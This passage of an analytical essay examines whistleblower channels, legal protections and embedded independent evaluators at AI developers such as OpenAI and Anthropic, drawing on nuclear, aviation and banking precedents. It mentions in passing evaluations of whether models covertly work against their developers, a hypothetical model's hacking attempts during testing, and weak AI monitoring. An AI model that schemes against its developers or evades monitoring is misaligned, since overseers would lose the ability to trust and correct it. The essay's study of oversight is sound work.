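As with Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal earlier in the year, the timing fits retaliation but doesn't prove it. Other employees had posted similar warnings, so public criticism alone doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these three. Korbak and Balesni stood out because they worked so closely with outsiders. OpenAI may have found a real problem with how they handled information, or it may have become suspicious of such contact. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who had shared similar material with the same people but had never criticised the company in public.

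The accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI refers to "clear policies" on sensitive information, while Korbak and colleagues say that the company was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along. A company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets without having one about what to tell evaluators it has invited in. The manager who dismissed Korbak may also have mentioned METR and left out other findings.

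OpenAI has not said which policies the three broke, what information was involved or who received it. It did not directly answer questions about which policies were broken or how it protects staff who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, although it presumably knows what Korbak told it. His messages to METR, and the policy in force when he sent each one, could settle much of his case.

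In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier, according to the blog post *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*. Aschenbrenner says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't also written a memo about its security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months before the dismissal. That alliance is a third possible explanation, so the case is weak evidence about the dismissals in 2026.

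Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October 2026 to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on new models until there was independent oversight.

Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on November 16 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR and Apollo Research among the evaluators who would work inside the company. This fits OpenAI's claim that it had no objection to outside scrutiny. It doesn't show whether OpenAI treated the three researchers fairly, since a company can welcome evaluators and still want tighter control over which employees talk to them.

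### A job that consists of sharing

In Burt's theory, brokers are valuable because information flows through them, but that flow is also a danger for a company with secrets. Korbak could help METR only by telling it things that outsiders didn't know. An evaluator probably won't learn anything important without receiving sensitive information. But a single message about the design of an unreleased model could help a competitor for months, and the company can't take it back.

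Someone in such a job will almost certainly make mistakes. If an employee sends an evaluator 400 messages during an investigation and is right 99% of the time about what is safe to share, then on average four messages will contain something they shouldn't, and the chance of making no mistakes is only about 2%. A colleague who never speaks to outsiders will have a spotless record without being any more careful. If the company later reads the messages, it may find in good faith that the employee broke the rules several times. Whether that amounts to misconduct depends on how serious the mistakes were and whether the employee hid them. The public doesn't know either of these things about Korbak.

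People with outside contacts are also natural suspects after a leak. When The Information published its article about monitoring, anyone at OpenAI looking for the source would soon have thought of staff who worked on monitoring and often spoke to other organisations. Starting with them is sensible, but it means that a company investigates its brokers more often than other staff and so finds more of their mistakes.

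Unwritten limits are especially hard to see. Korbak and colleagues say they followed "working norms", meaning what coworkers were doing and managers seemed to accept. Such norms can change without an announcement, and an employee then learns of the change only by breaking the new norm. A manager who was relaxed about a shared document in August may object to it in late September, after a leak and several embarrassing discoveries about the company's agents.

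Written rules would help, and the three researchers asked for them. OpenAI could list what a contact may share freely, what needs approval and what is off limits. But approval takes time, and if METR had waited a day for the answer to each follow-up question, its six days in the building would have allowed about six rounds of questions. OpenAI might do better to settle most categories before the evaluators arrive and keep someone on call to decide the rest.

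Rules would also protect the company. If OpenAI had given Korbak a written list and he had ignored it, the company could have told staff which item he broke without revealing the information itself, and they would have known what to avoid. Without a list, employees can only guess, and cautious ones will give up some contact that the company never meant to forbid.

An employee who tells an outside evaluator too much may be fired within a week. Answering only the exact question is safer for the employee, even if that means not mentioning a second set of logs. The omission will probably go unnoticed because the evaluator doesn't know the logs exist.

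## Reporting channels, legal protection and independent reviewers

Companies and lawmakers have tried to make it less risky for employees to speak up through hotlines, formal rights to disagree, legal protection and, most recently, outside reviewers who work inside the company. These measures could improve safety even if the attention a warning gets still depends just as much on whom its author knows. Suppose a company examines 80% of the concerns that well-connected employees raise and 30% of everyone else's. A hotline that raises the second figure to 60% makes connections matter less, while one that raises both figures by ten points makes the company more responsive but leaves the gap between them unchanged. Researchers don't seem to have measured this gap, so the evidence is indirect.

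### Hotlines

A hotline lets an employee report a problem by phone or online, often anonymously, to people outside the usual chain of command. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American public companies and found that companies whose staff used the system more had fewer lawsuits and fines. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, they linked a one-standard-deviation increase in use to 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

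Some executives see reports as bad news. According to NAVEX Global (2018), which supplied the data, many leadership teams told the researchers that their goal was zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the hotline.

The study can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and treat people better. The largest share of the reports also concerned human resources, according to JD Supra. Someone investigating a harassment complaint has a policy to apply and witnesses to interview. But if Ruth reports that the test software cut off a model's hacking attempts, the investigator needs someone who can read the logs. That will probably be Daniel, who helped build the software and is the same person her concern would have reached without the hotline.

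Anonymity also works badly in small teams. If only four people have seen the logs, Ruth's manager has a one-in-four chance of guessing who reported them. If Ruth has a friend in another department, she could ask them to file the report instead. The company might well take it seriously, since an article by Welch, published by NAVEX Global, argues that secondhand reports are more credible than people used to think.

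### A right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gives its own staff two formal ways to disagree. Employees who help write or review a document can refuse to agree to it and put their reasons in writing, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Employees who object to an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of specialists then studies the objection, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. According to an NRC history, the agency created this process in about 1976, apparently because some staff had taken technical concerns to the public.

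This would suit Ruth's kind of concern better than a hotline, because an employee can file even if nobody has broken a rule, and the agency must answer whether or not a senior person likes the employee. But Ruth has only two days, and in 2000 the agency's inspector general found that cases could go on for years (*Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*).

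NRC staff rarely use the agency's differing professional opinion process. NRC (2014) counted 28 such opinions since 2004 in an agency of nearly 4,000 people, or roughly one a year for every 1,400 employees. The NRC's managers considered the process sound. Informal discussion may settle most disagreements before anyone needs to file, but fear could also explain the low number.

Some evidence suggests that employees fear reprisal for raising concerns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that 77% of NRC employees in a 2015 survey said it was safe to speak up there, but only 64% thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. One in five had heard of someone who had met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. A few cases could produce that figure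 if people talked about them, so it doesn't mean that one in five dissenters suffered. An informal network can therefore ruin a formal channel's reputation by spreading news of a few cases.

In a leaked study of people who had filed differing opinions, everyone who answered in 2016 said they had been left out of work activities and passed over for advancement, Utility Dive reported. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC, warns that only one person may have answered. Still, the complaint shows a kind of exclusion that rules can't easily prevent. Even if the NRC forbids managers to dismiss a dissenter, it can't make colleagues ask that person for advice. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, was still recommending changes to the process for differing opinions and more trust-building between offices.

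NASA went further after the loss of Columbia. The accident board recommended a technical authority that would own the engineering requirements, approve every exception to them, and have no responsibility for budgets or schedules. Under the system NASA eventually adopted, engineering, safety and medical officials have their own chains of command. If they disagree with a programme manager, they can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

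The system was publicly tested before the shuttle Discovery's launch in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally recorded that they opposed the flight because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted this because the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and Discovery landed safely. In 1986 a manager had been able to keep Thiokol's objection from his superiors, but in 2006 the objections reached Griffin under the objectors' names, and he had to overrule them openly.

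That is a real improvement, although it guarantees only that a concern will be heard, not that it will cause a delay. An ordinary engineer must still convince someone in the technical chain, who may be an old friend of the programme manager. The authority to refuse exceptions to a requirement is also no help if nobody has written the requirement, as with the temperature of Challenger's O-rings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is less independent than NASA's officials, since the leaders who can overrule the group also appoint it.

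### Teaching people to speak

Around 1980, airlines began to train crews to question their captains, after investigators linked several crashes to junior officers who hinted at a danger without insisting on it. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training. Crews generally liked it, and many studies found better attitudes or behaviour in simulators, but few could show an effect on safety because accidents are too rare for most airlines to measure one.

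In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported that annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in 74 American veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams, and by 7% in 34 that had not yet done so. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, and the programme included checklists, briefings and debriefings as well as lessons in speaking up.

Those additions may account for most of the effect. In a 2016 experiment, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave some anaesthetists a short workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation and gave others the workshop afterwards. The first group challenged their colleagues no more than the second. A workshop may do little by itself, but in a briefing someone asks each person for their doubts. If the chair of Ruth's advisory group wanted to hear such doubts and asked every tester before a launch which result they trusted least, Ruth could answer without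 Daniel's encouragement or Ingrid's phone number.

### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law written to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but the House Democrats' request to Altman in October 2026 suggests that no such federal law was yet in force. The EU's AI Act relies on an older directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law.

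| | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or fix the problem | Most other staff, contractors, and disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators |
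| EU AI Act, with the whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants, and people who help them report | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Dangerous conduct that breaks no rule |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Superiors, federal authorities and Congress | Disclosures to the press |

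SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporter every month, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. The monthly update addresses a common complaint that nobody hears what happened to a warning.

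SB 53 protects some of the people who discover problems but few of the go-betweens who pass them on. Ruth's job is to assess risk, so the law probably covers her. Whether it covers her concern is less clear, because a one-in-three chance that a score is wrong may not amount to a specific and substantial danger. Ingrid, who works on the launch, probably isn't covered even if she carries the warning to the chair. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but that doesn't help when nobody has broken one.

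The European directive suits informal networks better because it also protects colleagues who help the person reporting. It requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption resource centre. Since August 2, 2026, the protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports directly. But an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use European employment protections against an American employer.

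Company policies can fill some of these gaps or widen them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report, and later that year published a policy that offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report about a breach of its safety policy. This is a sensible defence against a compromised recipient, but it is most useful to employees who already know which executives are friends.

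### Reviewers inside the building

A law protects Ruth after she decides to speak, but a reviewer with access to the test logs might find the problem even if she says nothing.

Outside evaluators have usually tested models rather than companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside groups early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model.

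In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's best-known review from that month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, rather than under this arrangement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic requested no redactions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate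 for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

One unredacted document was therefore enough to change an outsider's view of the company's monitoring. But Anthropic's staff wrote it, so METR couldn't learn of a tester's doubt if those staff never heard it.

METR got deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version expressed less certainty and described a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast,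 Mostly Redacted* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

So the evaluators caught a doubt that had become weaker between the private report and the public one, as Ruth's did when Ingrid passed it on. But the public can't check their reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of British MPs asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused because the material could help other developers move faster. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded on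 the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI's four pilots are narrower. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but the programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the company statements that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

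| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
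| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. This access could matter more than the published report. In 2023 OpenAI's directors relied on two insiders for most of their information. A reviewer with a right to address the committee gives directors a source who doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

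Reviews can also lead to changes. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. By May, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. That shows a reviewer improving the argument for a decision, but not that a review has ever stopped a launch.

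### Loyal reviewers and leaked secrets

If one employee in 50 knows about a serious problem and a reviewer interviews 15 employees chosen at random, there is only a 26% chance that any of them knows about it. Reviewers don't choose at random, though, and a friend inside the company can tell them whom to ask.

The main reason to doubt independent reviewers is their friendships with staff at the AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly by citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments,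 but it uses free access and computing credits from AI companies. METR also acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies shaped how it worked.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but bank examiners can become too deferential to the banks they supervise. The finance professor David Beim found this at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when he reviewed it in 2009, after the financial crisis. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding and then fired her in 2012. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

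But inspectors don't always become loyal to the people they work alongside. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how long they stay at one site. One of them, Michael Peck, spent about five years at California's Diablo Canyon plant and then filed a differing professional opinion arguing that it should shut down until its owner proved it could withstand nearby earthquake faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014.

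Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers still choose their own reviewers. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods address personal loyalty, but a developer might not invite back an evaluator who is too critical. Having a third party assign evaluators would remove that pressure, even if they still had friends at the company.

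Assigning an independent reviewer to an AI developer is harder than assigning a pollution auditor, because AI safety has fewer settled measurements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify, so the evidence should be public. Without public evidence, even a well-chosen reviewer would replace one group's private judgement with another's. This argument is convincing for test methods and incident reports, but less so for training details that a rival could copy.

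Sharing confidential information with more people also increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company they are working with (METR, 2026). These precautions address much of the security concern, but they also keep evaluators from sharing findings, so two METR researchers could see the same flaw at two companies without ever learning that they had.

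Formal rules may also damage the trust that gets people to talk. Suppose Ruth mentions the cut-offs to an Apollo researcher over coffee. Apollo's rule about confirming what employees say guards against rumours, and a similar rule would have improved Sutskever's memo about Altman. But a request for confirmation could reveal that somebody on a very small team had talked, and Ruth may stop talking to the researcher. Apollo's best response would be to use her remark only as a hint about where to look, then find the fault in the logs without involving her.

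Aviation shows that a formal reporting system can protect trust as well as threaten it. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their mistakes and near misses to NASA instead of the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes the names and warns others about the hazard, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar service for AI developers could warn testers everywhere that evaluation software sometimes cuts off a model too early. Ruth could then find out whether this had happened elsewhere without revealing her company's problem to a former teammate at a rival.
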